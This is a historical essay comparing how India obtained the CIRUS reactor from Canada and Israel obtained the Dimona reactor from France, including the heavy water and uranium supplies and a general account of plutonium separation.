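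CIRUS reached criticality on 10 July 1960, and Nehru inaugurated it on 16 January 1961. The 1961 edition of the Canada Year Book, from Statistics Canada, treats construction and running-in as complete by the end of 1960. Ottawa may have considered the job finished, but the reactor did not run at its full 40 megawatts until 1963. The Indian history is more informative about what went wrong in between, and it is believable because it admits to faults.

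The first problem came from the change in the cooling system. In NRX, river water passed the fuel once and was discharged. The Trombay reactor recirculated its water, and solid particles in it settled on the fuel rods and blocked the flow of coolant. Operators cleaned the affected rods with chemicals and then controlled the water's chemistry much more tightly. Nobody at Chalk River had encountered this problem, so Canadian experience was of limited use.

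The aluminium cladding around the uranium also failed often. Failed cladding lets water reach the uranium and radioactive material leak into the coolant, so the operators have to find and remove the rod. The department solved this by thickening the aluminium. It does not record whether the failed rods were Indian or Canadian, so the earlier argument about the quality of Indian fuel remains unresolved. Meanwhile, algae grew in the ball tank, and the staff had to study them before they could remove them.

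CIRUS took about seven years to go from signing to full power, including three years after criticality. Although the reactor came from an experienced supplier and used a proven design, debugging it took as long as construction takes on many projects. Indian staff had to fix most of the faults themselves, and in doing so they learned things about running CIRUS that the Canadians had not been able to teach.

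### What India used again

Fuel-making was probably the most useful skill for a plutonium programme, because it let India refuel CIRUS without Canada. India could also use the skill for power stations. In 1963 Canada agreed to supply a 200-megawatt (electrical) reactor for Rajasthan and, as at Trombay, to provide half the first fuel loading and help India make the rest.

Char credits the good working relationship on CIRUS with leading to this larger deal, which gave AECL the foothold in the market it had hoped for. Indian engineers managed the Rajasthan project, while AECL took charge of the design and supplied parts that India could not yet make. Martin's report gives the Indian share as 55 percent for the first Rajasthan reactor and 75 percent for the second, which the two countries agreed on in 1966. CIRUS was not India's only source of reactor experience, but a generation of operators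 first handled a powerful heavy-water reactor there. The department also credits CIRUS and Apsara with giving it the confidence to design later reactors, including Dhruva, the larger plutonium producer of 1985.

India's reactor designers achieved much less outside the Canadian project. Char, who did not work on CIRUS, recalls that the Reactor Engineering Division lacked direction until about 1962. It tried to make graphite pure enough for reactors, designed a reactor to drive a railway locomotive, and studied cooling with organic liquids until a major fire ended the experiments. He considers all of this wasted effort and says good engineers left out of frustration. His one exception is Zerlina, a heavy-water reactor of almost no power that he built to test fuel arrangements. It started up in early 1961. The graphite project matters most for judging the value of Canada's help, because success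 would have given India a substitute for heavy water.

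## France's reactor for Israel

France sold Israel a reactor in secret and at a high price, whereas Canada announced its reactor for India at an international meeting and paid for about half of it. In 1993 a former French official said the contract with Israel was "still highly classified". Historians have had to reconstruct the sale from a journalist's book, the memories of people involved, and papers that American officials wrote after learning about Dimona in 1960.

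The historian Avner Cohen interviewed two former officials of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) in Paris in June 1993, and both commented on Péan's book *Les Deux bombes* (1982), which has an appendix of documents. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who ran the CEA's foreign relations and attended the first talks with Israel, calls the book "95 percent correct" in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (1993). André Finkelstein, who worked with Goldschmidt and knew part of the story, says in *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993) that the only new information in the book was that France helped with the separation plant.

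Cohen often described Péan's version and then asked the two men to confirm it, so their agreement with the book is weaker evidence than it looks. Both also said they knew little about some parts of the deal. Cohen adds in his notes on the first interview, *Bertrand Goldschmidt*, that when Goldschmidt claimed not to remember something, he was choosing not to remember it.

### Scientific ties

French and Israeli scientists knew each other well before their governments made any nuclear deal. Ernst David Bergmann, the chemist who chaired Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, was a friend of Goldschmidt and of Francis Perrin, a physicist and the CEA's high commissioner. Bergmann's patron Chaim Weizmann, Israel's first president, was a brother-in-law of the head of the firm that built France's first uranium plant.

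In about 1953 Bergmann offered to sell the CEA an Israeli method for extracting uranium from low-grade ore. According to Goldschmidt, Bergmann asked for 100 million old francs and accepted about 60 million. The next day he delivered five or six volumes of instructions, which the CEA passed to the company building its first ore-processing plant. The secret lost its value in 1955, when the Americans published the same method. French and Israeli scientists also worked together on heavy water. Goldschmidt told Cohen that there was "nothing really political before '56".

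David Ben-Gurion returned to power in Israel in 1955. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) reports that he asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, to find out how Israel could build the infrastructure for nuclear explosives. Bergmann preferred self-reliance, but Peres thought it pointless to reinvent what other countries already had and looked for a single supplier that would provide as complete a package as possible.

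Bergmann first asked the United States for a 10-megawatt natural-uranium heavy-water reactor and 10 tons of heavy water. According to the National Security Archive's *Before Dimona*, he played down the small amount of plutonium the reactor would make. If Israel had run it as hard as outsiders think it ran Dimona, it would have made about 2.6 kg of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb in about two years. The Americans replied in September 1956 that such a reactor would require stricter safeguards than those in their existing agreement with Israel, because it could produce plutonium. Israel dropped the request and later bought a 1-megawatt American pool reactor, which Cohen and Burr regard as camouflage for Dimona.

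### The understanding of September 1956

That month, Peres and Bergmann went to the CEA in Paris. Goldschmidt remembered the date as 13 September, while Péan's book gives it as the 17th and dates a basic agreement to the 21st. The meeting took place about six weeks before Israel, France and Britain attacked Egypt in the Suez campaign.

Goldschmidt recalled that the visitors asked for help towards "something like nuclear capacity". They argued that the Americans, who had always refused to guarantee Israel's existence, would probably do so once they saw it moving towards nuclear independence. He took this to mean that Israel had a vague idea of being able to build a bomb in ten or fifteen years. France could not have supplied a bomb, because the CEA did not yet know how to make one. Its first test was in February 1960.

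Canada's sale to India also influenced the French. Goldschmidt explained that selling a reactor abroad would earn an atomic energy commission respect, and Canada had just announced its sale "with great publicity". Pierre Guillaumat, the CEA's chief administrator, told Goldschmidt that his only regret was being unable to announce the sale to Israel.

Accounts differ on the size of the reactor France offered in September. Cohen and Burr describe it as a small research reactor. Goldschmidt told Cohen he had always had the impression that it was a 10- or 20-megawatt reactor that the operators could later run at higher power. He was recalling talks from 37 years earlier and admitted he might have forgotten when the larger size was introduced.

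Israeli, French and British leaders met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, to plan the attack on Egypt. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* describes three days of talks, ending on 24 October 1956. In his last autobiography, extracted in IFCJ's *How Israel Went Nuclear*, Peres recalls seeing the French foreign and defence ministers talking together and whispering to Ben-Gurion, "I think I can get it done now." Cohen and Burr write that the reactor deal received top-level political approval at Sèvres. The Jerusalem Post's *The French connection and Israel's alleged nuclear prowess* doubts that France and Israel reached even an informal deal there, and says they signed nothing. Peres is the main witness to a firm promise at Sèvres, and he had an obvious interest in emphasising his own role.

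### The agreement of 1957

Over the next year, the project grew into a much larger reactor with a separation plant. The usual explanation is the Suez crisis, in which France and Britain abandoned their invasion under American and Soviet pressure and the Soviet Union also threatened Israel. According to *Israel's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997), an account on the private website Nuclear Weapon Archive, Peres and the Israeli foreign minister, Golda Meir, met the French foreign and defence ministers on 7 November 1956 and seem to have secured a promise of help with a nuclear deterrent. Péan's book has a similar story, in which the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, felt indebted to Israel. When Cohen put this version to Goldschmidt, Goldschmidt said only that it was possible.

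The negotiations still took almost a year. Finkelstein blamed "messy French administration", but Goldschmidt recalled that Perrin, who had been happy to help Israel start work on atomic energy, hesitated when he learned that the package included a separation plant. Guillaumat could legally have acted alone, but he and Perrin had agreed to approve each other's foreign agreements. Goldschmidt went back and forth between their offices until Guillaumat lost patience and demanded a yes or no. Goldschmidt caught Perrin getting into his car in the courtyard and got his consent, which Perrin later accused him of extorting.

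*Phoenix*, Michael Bar-Zohar's biography of Peres, has the fullest account of the final day, which Ginsburg retells in *A back-dated deal with a toppled French PM*. On the morning of 30 September 1957, Guillaumat told Peres that the deal needed the approval of the government, which was close to collapse. Peres went to Christian Pineau, the foreign minister, who feared that in response the Americans would cut off help with France's own nuclear work and the Soviet Union might give Egypt nuclear weapons. Peres assured him that the reactor was for peaceful purposes and that Israel would consult France if that ever changed. Pineau agreed, the two men signed a paper, and Peres carried it to the prime minister's office himself.

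By then the prime minister was Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, who as defence minister had dealt with the Israelis at Sèvres. He spent all evening in parliament, where he lost a confidence vote on Algeria. He gave Peres his oral agreement late that night. At nine the next morning, no longer in power, he signed the agreement and dated it 30 September.

The signing therefore took place on 1 October 1957. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same biography, also gives that date. Another account, *September 30, 1957*, agrees about the false date but puts the fall of the government on 1 October, the day of the signing. That is unlikely, because Bourgès-Maunoury would then have had little reason to backdate his signature.

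The evidence for the backdating comes mainly from Peres. In his notes, Cohen treats Goldschmidt as a second witness, but in the published transcript Cohen tells the story and Goldschmidt answers that he was not involved at that level. Cohen also credits Goldschmidt with saying that the next prime minister, Félix Gaillard, learned of the Israeli agreement only months later. In the transcript, Goldschmidt says this about a secret weapons agreement France made with Germany and Italy. The tape has gaps, so he may have said more than the transcript shows. Goldschmidt also remembered Pineau as "entirely in favor" of helping Israel, while Bar-Zohar describes Pineau as the main opponent. Pineau may have become more cautious between 1956 and 1957.

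### The reactor called EL-102

The French numbered their heavy-water reactors with the letters EL, for *eau lourde*. EL-2 and EL-3 were research reactors at Saclay, near Paris, and the CEA called the Israeli project EL-102. Finkelstein thought that EL-3 had a power of about 6 megawatts, and Goldschmidt thought about 10. By either figure, Dimona's declared 26 megawatts was a large increase on the model. (Ben-Gurion's public announcement in December 1960 gave 24.)

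The best evidence for a higher power than the declared 26 megawatts comes from Manes Pratt, Dimona's director. According to Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, he told his American visitors in May 1961 that the French had done the design calculations, and confirmed that the reactor had three cooling loops, each able to remove 13 megawatts. Two loops could handle exactly the declared power, so Israel could have explained the third as a spare. Together, though, the three could remove 39 megawatts, so the reactor could operate at about 40 megawatts without any new cooling equipment.

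Cohen asked Finkelstein whether the Israelis had requested a reactor whose power they could raise later, and whether the French had understood why. Finkelstein said yes to both. The questions were leading, and Finkelstein did not know whether the contract covered the point.

Cohen read Finkelstein a passage from Péan's book which says that the plans in early 1958 were for 10 to 15 kg of plutonium a year. With its original fuel, a 26-megawatt reactor would have made only a little over 9 kg, even if it had run at full power every day of the year. A 39-megawatt reactor would have made an estimated 10 kg or so in a normal year, which is at the bottom of the planned range. So if Péan's figure is right, the planners never meant to run Dimona at 26 megawatts.

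France supplied the basic design and the calculations. According to Pratt, Israel chose natural uranium as the fuel. Israel probably asked for the extra capacity, and it told the French what it hoped to achieve. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Perrin publicly confirmed in 1986 that the French had conceived Dimona from the start as a complete complex for making nuclear weapons. This seems to conflict with Goldschmidt's description of a distant possibility, but Goldschmidt was describing the first meeting, while Perrin was describing the whole project as it turned out.

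### Why France agreed

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Cohen and Burr think the resulting crisis created the political opening for the first agreement that September. Guilt over Suez cannot explain that agreement, which came before the war, but it may explain why ministers later accepted a bigger reactor and a separation plant. The evidence for this comes mostly from Péan and from remarks that others attributed to Mollet. Goldschmidt had heard that Mollet, near the end of his life, considered saving Israel one of his greatest achievements.

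France was also fighting an independence movement in Algeria, and Finkelstein remembered "a very strong feeling against the Arab world". Israel was an ally against Egypt, and many French politicians and scientists also sympathised with it as a small state in danger. Finkelstein thought this friendship came before the Suez campaign and led to it. Goldschmidt, who was Jewish, kept some distance from the project so that nobody could accuse him of partiality.

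Finkelstein said that the CEA, French companies and the state electricity company were all trying to sell abroad. He also said that Mollet had agreed to sell Israel a reactor on condition that the price was very high. Guillaumat's motives are less clear. Finkelstein said that he was in favour "just to make money", while Goldschmidt described him as a great admirer of the Israelis.

Some French officials expected technical help in return. General Lavau, who represented the army on the CEA's governing committee, argued that many American physicists were Jewish and must be passing secrets to Israel, so France could get them too. Finkelstein called this argument stupid, and both he and Goldschmidt denied that Israel had given the CEA any important nuclear knowledge.

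The foreign ministry objected, and François de Rose, who handled atomic energy there, called the project madness and asked what the Americans would say. Much later, Abel Thomas, a former defence ministry official, claimed that Perrin had advised Mollet to supply Israel with a bomb, according to Fox News' *Documentary says Israel got nuclear weapons from France*. The claim is hard to believe, since France had no bomb to supply and Goldschmidt remembered Perrin resisting even the separation plant.

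The export motive explains the interest in a small reactor fairly well, but not why ministers took a serious risk with the Americans for a project they could not advertise. Political sympathy and the alliance against Egypt probably persuaded them. France could charge so much because Israel needed secrecy and had no other suppliers.

### A company under another name

The CEA chose a large engineering firm, the Société alsacienne de constructions mécaniques (SACM), as lead contractor. SACM had helped build Marcoule, the site in southern France where the CEA made plutonium for its own weapons. It agreed to work on Dimona only if its name did not appear, because Arab countries might blacklist it. The Israelis also wanted secrecy.

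According to Péan's book, SACM worked on the project under the name of a research and finance company, SCFE, which had its own letterhead and a false address. Staff near Dimona received their post through an address in Latin America. Pratt opened a permanent office in Paris and dealt directly with French manufacturers. Goldschmidt remembered him as a very good engineer with a bad temper: "there was always drama with Pratt". According to the same book, the first bulldozers arrived at the site in early 1958, months after the signing.

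According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, hundreds of French engineers and technicians came to Beersheba, the nearest large town. Yet the people in Paris who approved the work often knew little about it. Finkelstein said ministers took no interest in the technical details once they had approved the project. Goldschmidt said that after the CEA had made its agreements and given the firms permission to build, "it wasn't our problem". The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* quotes a flat official French denial to the Americans that the CEA was helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The denial was misleading, since it was literally true only because Dimona produced no electricity.

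Nobody has published the contract price. Finkelstein called the cost to Israel "terribly high" but did not know the figures. In his 1995 memoir, Peres wrote that he and Ben-Gurion had raised $40 million from friends of Israel around the world, about half the price of a reactor. That implies a total of about $80 million, nearly five times the figure usually given for CIRUS, though it is unclear whether that included the separation plant. Besides the industrial contracts, the CEA received a large cash bonus for its know-how. As a further payment to France, Israel had to buy two old French ships, which Finkelstein described as "completely dilapidated".

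### De Gaulle's order to stop

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, after the work had begun. On 17 June he stopped the secret weapons agreement with Germany and Italy, but he left the Israeli project alone for another two years. Goldschmidt suspected, without proof, that Jacques Soustelle, the pro-Israeli minister in charge of atomic energy, had kept the project from de Gaulle. He was unsure whether de Gaulle was unaware of it or did not appreciate its importance.

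In 1960 the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told de Gaulle that France had to stop work on the separation plant. De Gaulle met Ben-Gurion in Paris that June and, according to Goldschmidt, decided that France would finish the reactor but stop supplying materials and end its work on the plant. Finkelstein attributed the decision to Algeria, where de Gaulle wanted to make peace and needed to offer the Arab governments something. The search for a settlement threatened a project that the Algerian war had helped Israel to get. Historians also point to de Gaulle's belief that a great power should not share its nuclear capability, although he allowed other military cooperation with Israel to grow.

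After months of negotiation, France and Israel reached a compromise in November 1960. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the reactor could go ahead if Israel promised not to make weapons and announced the project publicly, and French work on the separation plant would stop. In December, after the Americans had found out, Couve de Murville admitted to the US secretary of state that France had helped. According to American documents published by Cohen and Burr, he called Dimona a replica of the Marcoule plant and said that France would receive any plutonium it made. This description of the reactor was wrong, because Marcoule's reactors used graphite and Dimona used heavy water.

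French work at Dimona continued after the order. Finkelstein heard the story from a man named Ertaud, who ran the company building the reactor. Ertaud said that orders came from Paris to stop the project immediately and dismiss all the company's staff. He obeyed, and the same day the Israelis started another company and hired the same people to finish the job. "Even under de Gaulle it could be done!" Finkelstein told Cohen, laughing. He added that de Gaulle probably knew the work was continuing, and that the French government needed an official position to show the Arab states.

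Ertaud was in a good position to know, but Finkelstein was repeating his story more than thirty years later and could not give a date. Other evidence supports the general point. According to a Hebrew biography that Cohen cited, Peres and Couve de Murville agreed that government help would end but that Saint-Gobain, the French firm building the separation plant, could complete its existing contracts. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on Bar-Zohar's biography, says the two countries ended their cooperation agreements in 1961 but France helped Israel finish Dimona.

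Goldschmidt disagreed in part. He thought equipment deliveries had stopped in 1960, and said he did not know how the Israelis had continued. Both accounts may be right, because a French engineer could work for a new employer even if the French government blocked his former company's shipments. The order came more than two years after construction had begun. By then France had already supplied the design, private firms had contracts to fulfil, and trained engineers were on site. De Gaulle could end official help, but Israel could already obtain much of what it needed without it.

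### When the reactor started

Accounts of Dimona's first criticality range from 1962 to 1964. The earliest date comes from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, which cites no document for it. According to the same account, Norwegian inspectors checked the heavy water in April 1961, before it went into the reactor, so criticality cannot have come earlier. In December 1960, while the site was still under construction, American intelligence estimated that Israel would have some weapon-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, possibly as early as 1962, but such forecasts seldom allow for delays.

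Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin start their production estimates in about 1964, when they assume the reactor was running at 39 to 40 megawatts. A reactor must reach criticality before it can run at that power, so their date is compatible with a start some months earlier. The evidence best fits a start at the end of 1963, and any plutonium the reactor made before 1964 would have been too little to affect the date of Israel's first bombs.

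On that dating, Dimona took a little over six years from signing to criticality, compared with just over four for CIRUS. If Dimona ran at about 40 megawatts from 1964, it reached full power six to seven years after the agreement. CIRUS, which had early faults, took about seven. The confusion of 1960 may have delayed the Israeli project somewhat. Outsiders have no figures for Dimona's first months of operation, so its quick rise to full power remains an assumption.

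## The heavy water and uranium that ran the reactors

India's Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor ran on American heavy water, and Israel's French-supplied Dimona reactor ran on Norwegian heavy water that came through Britain. India increasingly made its own uranium fuel, while Israel bought uranium first from France and then from Argentina.

### One load for decades

A heavy-water reactor needs almost its full load of heavy water before it can start. The water has to surround the fuel rods to a certain depth to slow enough of the neutrons. If the water is too shallow, too many neutrons escape or are absorbed by uranium-238, and the chain reaction dies out. A state with half the water it needs may therefore produce no plutonium.

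A reactor loses heavy water mainly through leaks and evaporation. Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987) puts the loss for a reactor like Dimona at about 0.5 percent a year, or 100 kg of a 20-tonne load. At that rate, more than 85 percent of the water that went into Dimona in 1963 would still have been there when the article appeared. A heavy water supplier therefore has most of its influence before delivery, while a uranium supplier can threaten to stop at any time because the reactor needs uranium continually.

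### American water for CIRUS

The United States sold India about 19 tonnes of heavy water for CIRUS in return for a peaceful-use pledge. The "US" in CIRUS stands for "United States". *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent on the day of India's test, dates the American promise to 1956. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) dates the sale to 1960. Both are probably right, since India didn't need the water until the reactor was ready to fill.

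India opened its own heavy-water plant at Nangal, in the Punjab, in 1962. The Wisconsin Project quotes an output of 9 to 12 tonnes a year for the plant around 1980. If Nangal ran at that rate from the beginning, it would have taken about two years to fill CIRUS, so India could have started the reactor on its own water in about 1964, four years later than it did.

India had much more trouble getting heavy water for the larger reactors that followed. In 1969 and 1971 it ordered two more heavy-water plants, for Baroda and Tuticorin, from a French-Swiss consortium, and Norway's main producer, Norsk Hydro, sent its chief heavy-water engineer to advise. The nominal capacity of India's plants eventually exceeded 300 tonnes a year, but they never made more than 50 tonnes a year until the mid-1980s. In 1976, according to a cable in the Ford Library, India was expecting Soviet heavy water for its second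 Rajasthan power reactor, under IAEA safeguards. That year Norway refused Norsk Hydro permission to sell to India. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, India then smuggled in 27.7 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water for uninspected reactors, 15.2 tonnes through Germany and Switzerland in 1983 and 12.5 tonnes through Romania in 1986.

### Was the American water still in CIRUS?

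After India's 1974 test, American officials had to say whether their heavy water had helped make the plutonium. The best-known account of their response is from Paul Leventhal, then a Senate committee staffer and later head of the Nuclear Control Institute, which campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005) that an Atomic Energy Commission official telephoned him on the day of the test to say that the United States "had absolutely nothing to do with it" and that the problem was Canada's.

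Two years later, the committee asked the State Department about the heavy water. The department replied that the water had leaked from CIRUS at 10 percent a year, so none remained after ten years, when India produced the plutonium for its test. Canada told the committee that the loss was less than 1 percent a year. Leventhal argued that, at that rate, more than 90 percent of the American water was still in the reactor after ten years.

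His arithmetic is sound. Replacement water mixes with the old, so each year's leak removes a share of the remaining American water. At 10 percent a year, about 35 percent of the original load would remain after ten years, and at 1 percent about 90 percent. Canada's figure is also consistent with the 0.5 percent that Foreign Policy gives for Dimona. The ten-year starting point is doubtful too, as Leventhal pointed out. CIRUS could make enough plutonium for the device in a year or two, and India's separation plant had been open since the mid-1960s. Some or all of the plutonium could have come from fuel removed from the reactor long before 1970.

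Leventhal was less reliable on the secrecy of the sale. He said the American role was covered up until his committee exposed it in 1976. But the Atomic Energy Commission's August 1974 paper says the supply was "widely known" and that the Canadians had mentioned it publicly several times since the test. The cable sent on the day of the test also discusses the supply openly with an ambassador. The committee's real discovery was that the official excuse was false. Leventhal was recalling these events three decades later, in a talk against a new nuclear agreement with India, and the text circulates as a repost on an Indian defence forum. Arms Control Wonk's *CIRUS* (2005), a blog post from the same month, confirms that he was due to speak at the event.

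India may also have replaced the American heavy water in CIRUS with its own. By the early 1970s Nangal had probably made enough to replace the whole load, and the commission's paper refers carefully to the "use, or non-use" of American water. But India had no technical reason to make the exchange, and its new power reactors needed all the heavy water the country could get. Even if India did replace the water later, CIRUS had started on the American load and could not have made plutonium in its first years without it.

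### How Israel got Norwegian water

Bergmann, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, began pressing his government in 1955 to obtain 20 tonnes of heavy water, cheaply and if possible without safeguards. Outside the United States, only Norsk Hydro could sell that much. Norway first replied that it could deliver nothing before the end of 1960. In August 1956 Bergmann wrote to his friend Gunnar Randers, who directed Norway's atomic energy institute, to ask for 10 tonnes. Randers answered that there was a "good chance" later on.

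Cohen and Burr cite an August 1957 letter from Randers to the head of Noratom, a new company set up to promote Norway's nuclear industry, explaining that Israel needed the water for a 40-megawatt "production reactor" running on natural uranium. He wrote it weeks before France and Israel signed their agreement, so it adds to the evidence from Péan's book and the cooling loops that Israel planned a more powerful reactor than it declared. It also means at least one senior Norwegian knew what kind of reactor the water was for.

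Freytag's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* describes a document in which Hans Engen, a senior official in the Norwegian foreign ministry, asked why Israel was willing to pay twice the American price. He concluded that Israel wanted to avoid strict American inspection, and that a purely civilian project would have had no reason to. The ministry insisted on safeguards, and Israel eventually accepted them. On 25 February 1959 the two countries exchanged documents in which Israel promised to use the water peacefully, not to pass it on without permission, and to let Norway inspect it. Norway used its right to inspect only once, in 1961, before the reactor had started, when a former defence minister on a private visit took two samples.

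Norsk Hydro dropped out because it feared losing its Arab customers for fertiliser. Noratom instead bought back heavy water that Britain had purchased from Norway in 1956 and no longer wanted. Norway probably did not issue an export licence for the sale, although Foreign Policy says that Noratom's backers pushed one through the foreign ministry. In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959), Olaf Solli, the Norwegian official in charge of atomic matters, said that the sale went through Britain so that Norway could avoid issuing a licence. A licence could have put Norway in political difficulty and harmed a Norwegian fertiliser plant in Egypt.

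Britain gained as well. Dawn's *How Britain gave Israel the nuclear bomb* values the surplus at £1.5 million and says that, because the water formally went back to Norway, British officials could say safeguards were not their responsibility. According to Indymedia UK (2005), which reposted a BBC investigation, Israeli ships collected half the water from a British port in June 1959 and the other half a year later. The BBC found no evidence that anyone had consulted British ministers.

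Britain did not tell Washington about the sale. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, told the BBC he was "astonished" to learn of it, according to The Washington Times (2005). But Solli had told an American official about it in June 1959, without giving the quantity. The memorandum of that conversation got lost in the middle ranks of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior officials did not see it until December 1960. By then Israel had all 20 tonnes. When Israel asked Britain for more in 1961, after the press had exposed Dimona, the Foreign Office refused.

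### French and American top-ups

Whether 20 tonnes was enough depends on the power at which Israel ran the reactor. By comparison with Indian reactors, Foreign Policy estimates that Dimona needed about 18 tonnes at 24 megawatts, 12 to slow the neutrons and 6 to carry away the heat. More power requires more coolant, so by the same method 39 megawatts would take nearly 22 tonnes, slightly more than Norway had sold. The method is rough, but such a shortfall would be a plausible reason for Israel to look for a few tonnes more.

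Péan's book describes a secret French delivery of heavy water in 1960. In this account, a senior official of the French Atomic Energy Commission collected several tonnes from Saclay and had three small trucks take the barrels to the garage under his Paris office. Israeli agents moved them to a military airfield, and a French plane flew them to Israel by way of Sicily. France had water to spare, since it had imported 36.5 tonnes from the United States by 1960 and its EL-3 reactor needed only 4.1 tonnes. But neither American nor Norwegian records mention a transfer, and France had promised not to re-export the water without permission.

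Foreign Policy adds that suppliers always sell heavy-water reactors with the water included, so France had probably agreed to supply it. This argument is weak, because Israel was trying to buy 20 tonnes from Norway while it was negotiating with France. According to JTA's *Israel Rejects Request That It Clarify for the IAEA*, Israel told Norway in 1987 that the Norwegian shipments were two among several and that nobody could trace them separately. The claim fits Péan's story, but it also gave Israel a convenient reason to refuse an inspection, so the French shipment is possible but unproven.

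The additional American supply is better documented. In 1963 the United States sent Israel 3.9 tonnes of heavy water, and the earliest US records give the destination by a code that then meant Dimona. A later list gave the same code to the Technion, a university in Haifa. Wisconsin Project's *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* reports Israel's claim that it never used the water, which is under international inspection. But the IAEA inspected almost no heavy water before the late 1970s, so nobody outside Israel can say where the water was for about the first fifteen years.

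Norway sold Israel one more tonne of heavy water in 1970, bringing the total to 21 tonnes. In 1991 Israel sold 10.5 tonnes back and said that it had used up the rest. At a loss of 0.5 percent a year, about 18 tonnes should have remained, so either Dimona lost water about five times as fast or Israel kept some of it. A Norwegian nuclear scientist said at the time that losses that high were possible. If Dimona kept running after the sale, as outside estimates of its output assume, Israel must already have had other heavy water.

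### India's uranium

CIRUS needed roughly 6 to 9 tonnes of uranium a year, assuming the capacity factors that the International Panel on Fissile Materials uses. India made its own fuel rods and had its own ore at Jaduguda in Bihar, where it opened a mill in the late 1960s. Before then, it could extract small amounts of uranium from the monazite sands it was already processing for thorium.

Foreign Policy says, without giving a source, that France "reportedly" refined the uranium for India's first heavy-water reactor, with no conditions on its use. This does not necessarily contradict the Indian account, because India could have made the rods itself from uranium refined in France. If the claim is true, India's early fuel was less home-made than its official history suggests. But CIRUS used so little uranium that India could not have depended on France for long.

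### Israel's search for uranium

Israel began surveying the Negev for uranium in 1949 and later built pilot plants to extract it from the phosphate rock there, but concluded that this would cost too much. France supplied the first uranium for Dimona. According to the French diplomat Jean-Marie Soutou, Israel had to send the used fuel back to France, which kept "meticulous" records of what went in and came out. If Israel had obeyed, it would have had no plutonium from French uranium. But the agreement was "loosely drafted" and did not forbid Israel from using uranium from other sources.

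In 1963 the French foreign ministry demanded that Israel buy uranium only from France, and when Israel refused, the ministry held up deliveries. It also blocked a sale from Gabon, a former French colony, by buying the uranium first. In January 1964 a French official told the American embassy that Dimona could run for only a few weeks without new supplies.

Israel had already found another seller. The National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013) traces three Argentine sales of yellowcake: 6 tonnes in 1960 (through two German firms), 10 tonnes in 1962 and up to 100 tonnes from 1963. An Argentine atomic energy official later said that all of it went to Israel. Canadian intelligence discovered the largest deal in the spring of 1964. British officials told the Americans, who doubted the report until September, when the U.S. Embassy in Buenos Aires confirmed that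 Argentina had authorised the sale of 100 tonnes over three years. Argentina asked Israel to promise peaceful use but did not ask for inspections. When American scientists visiting Dimona in 1966 asked where the yellowcake was, their hosts said that was a question for "higher officials".

A hundred tonnes of yellowcake contains about 85 tonnes of uranium. Jacob Koop, a Canadian intelligence analyst, estimated in 1964 that Dimona would need 16 to 20 tonnes a year. At that rate, the purchase would last four or five years. At the very low burn-up that Vanunu later described, it would have lasted about three. Either way, Israel could now make plutonium that France had no claim to. Buying yellowcake also implies that Israel could purify uranium and make its own fuel rods, or expected to be able to soon.

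By June 1965 a British diplomat had estimated that Israel had bought 190 tonnes of uranium in total, enough to run Dimona until about 1970 at its early rate of 27 tonnes a year. In 1968 Israel obtained another 200 tonnes by diverting a ship carrying Belgian uranium in barrels marked *Plumbat*, from the Latin for lead. *Foreign Policy* also lists South Africa among the early suppliers.

### Which was harder to replace

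Before their reactors started, both countries would have found heavy water harder to replace than uranium. India had uranium ore but did not open a heavy-water plant until two years after CIRUS first ran. Israel could make heavy water only in laboratory quantities, and in the early 1960s only the United States and Norway had any to export. By contrast, at least four countries sold Israel uranium or failed to keep it within their controls. Uranium was also cheaper. At Argentina's minimum price of $15 a kilogram, 100 tonnes cost $1.5 million, while Britain's surplus heavy water was worth about $4.2 million.

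Uranium became the greater worry afterwards. Britain's refusal to sell more heavy water in 1961 did not stop Dimona, but France's withholding of uranium two years later could have shut it down within weeks if Israel had not already turned to Argentina. Cohen and Burr think that if the Americans had discovered Dimona one or two years earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. Pressure on Norway would have had to come before June 1959, when Israeli ships first collected the heavy water.

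## The plants that separated the plutonium

CIRUS and Dimona made plutonium, but it stayed inside intensely radioactive fuel rods until a separation plant extracted it. India built its plant at Trombay in less than six years, using published chemistry and perhaps some American drawings. Israel bought a French plant, which took about eight years to reach its first trial runs.

### Why the plutonium has to come out chemically

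The plutonium in a used fuel rod, less than a kilogram per tonne of fuel in India and Israel, is scattered atom by atom through the metal. To collect it, operators have to dissolve the whole rod, chemically separate the solution into uranium, plutonium and waste, and then turn the purified plutonium into metal.

Plutonium can be separated from uranium by ordinary chemistry because they are different elements. The two main isotopes of uranium, by contrast, behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a state that wants a uranium bomb needs an enrichment plant that exploits the tiny difference in their weights.

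Radiation makes separating plutonium difficult. Used fuel from a power station contains more than 200 isotopes, according to the journalist Praful Bidwai's *Reprocessing Spent N-Fuel* (1983), and many of them give off penetrating gamma rays. Workers therefore have to run the process from behind thick shielding. The used fuel also makes the inside of the plant radioactive. Before staff can mend a leaking pipe, they have to wash out the radioactive material, which creates more waste, so faults that would be minor in an ordinary chemical works can stop production for a long time.

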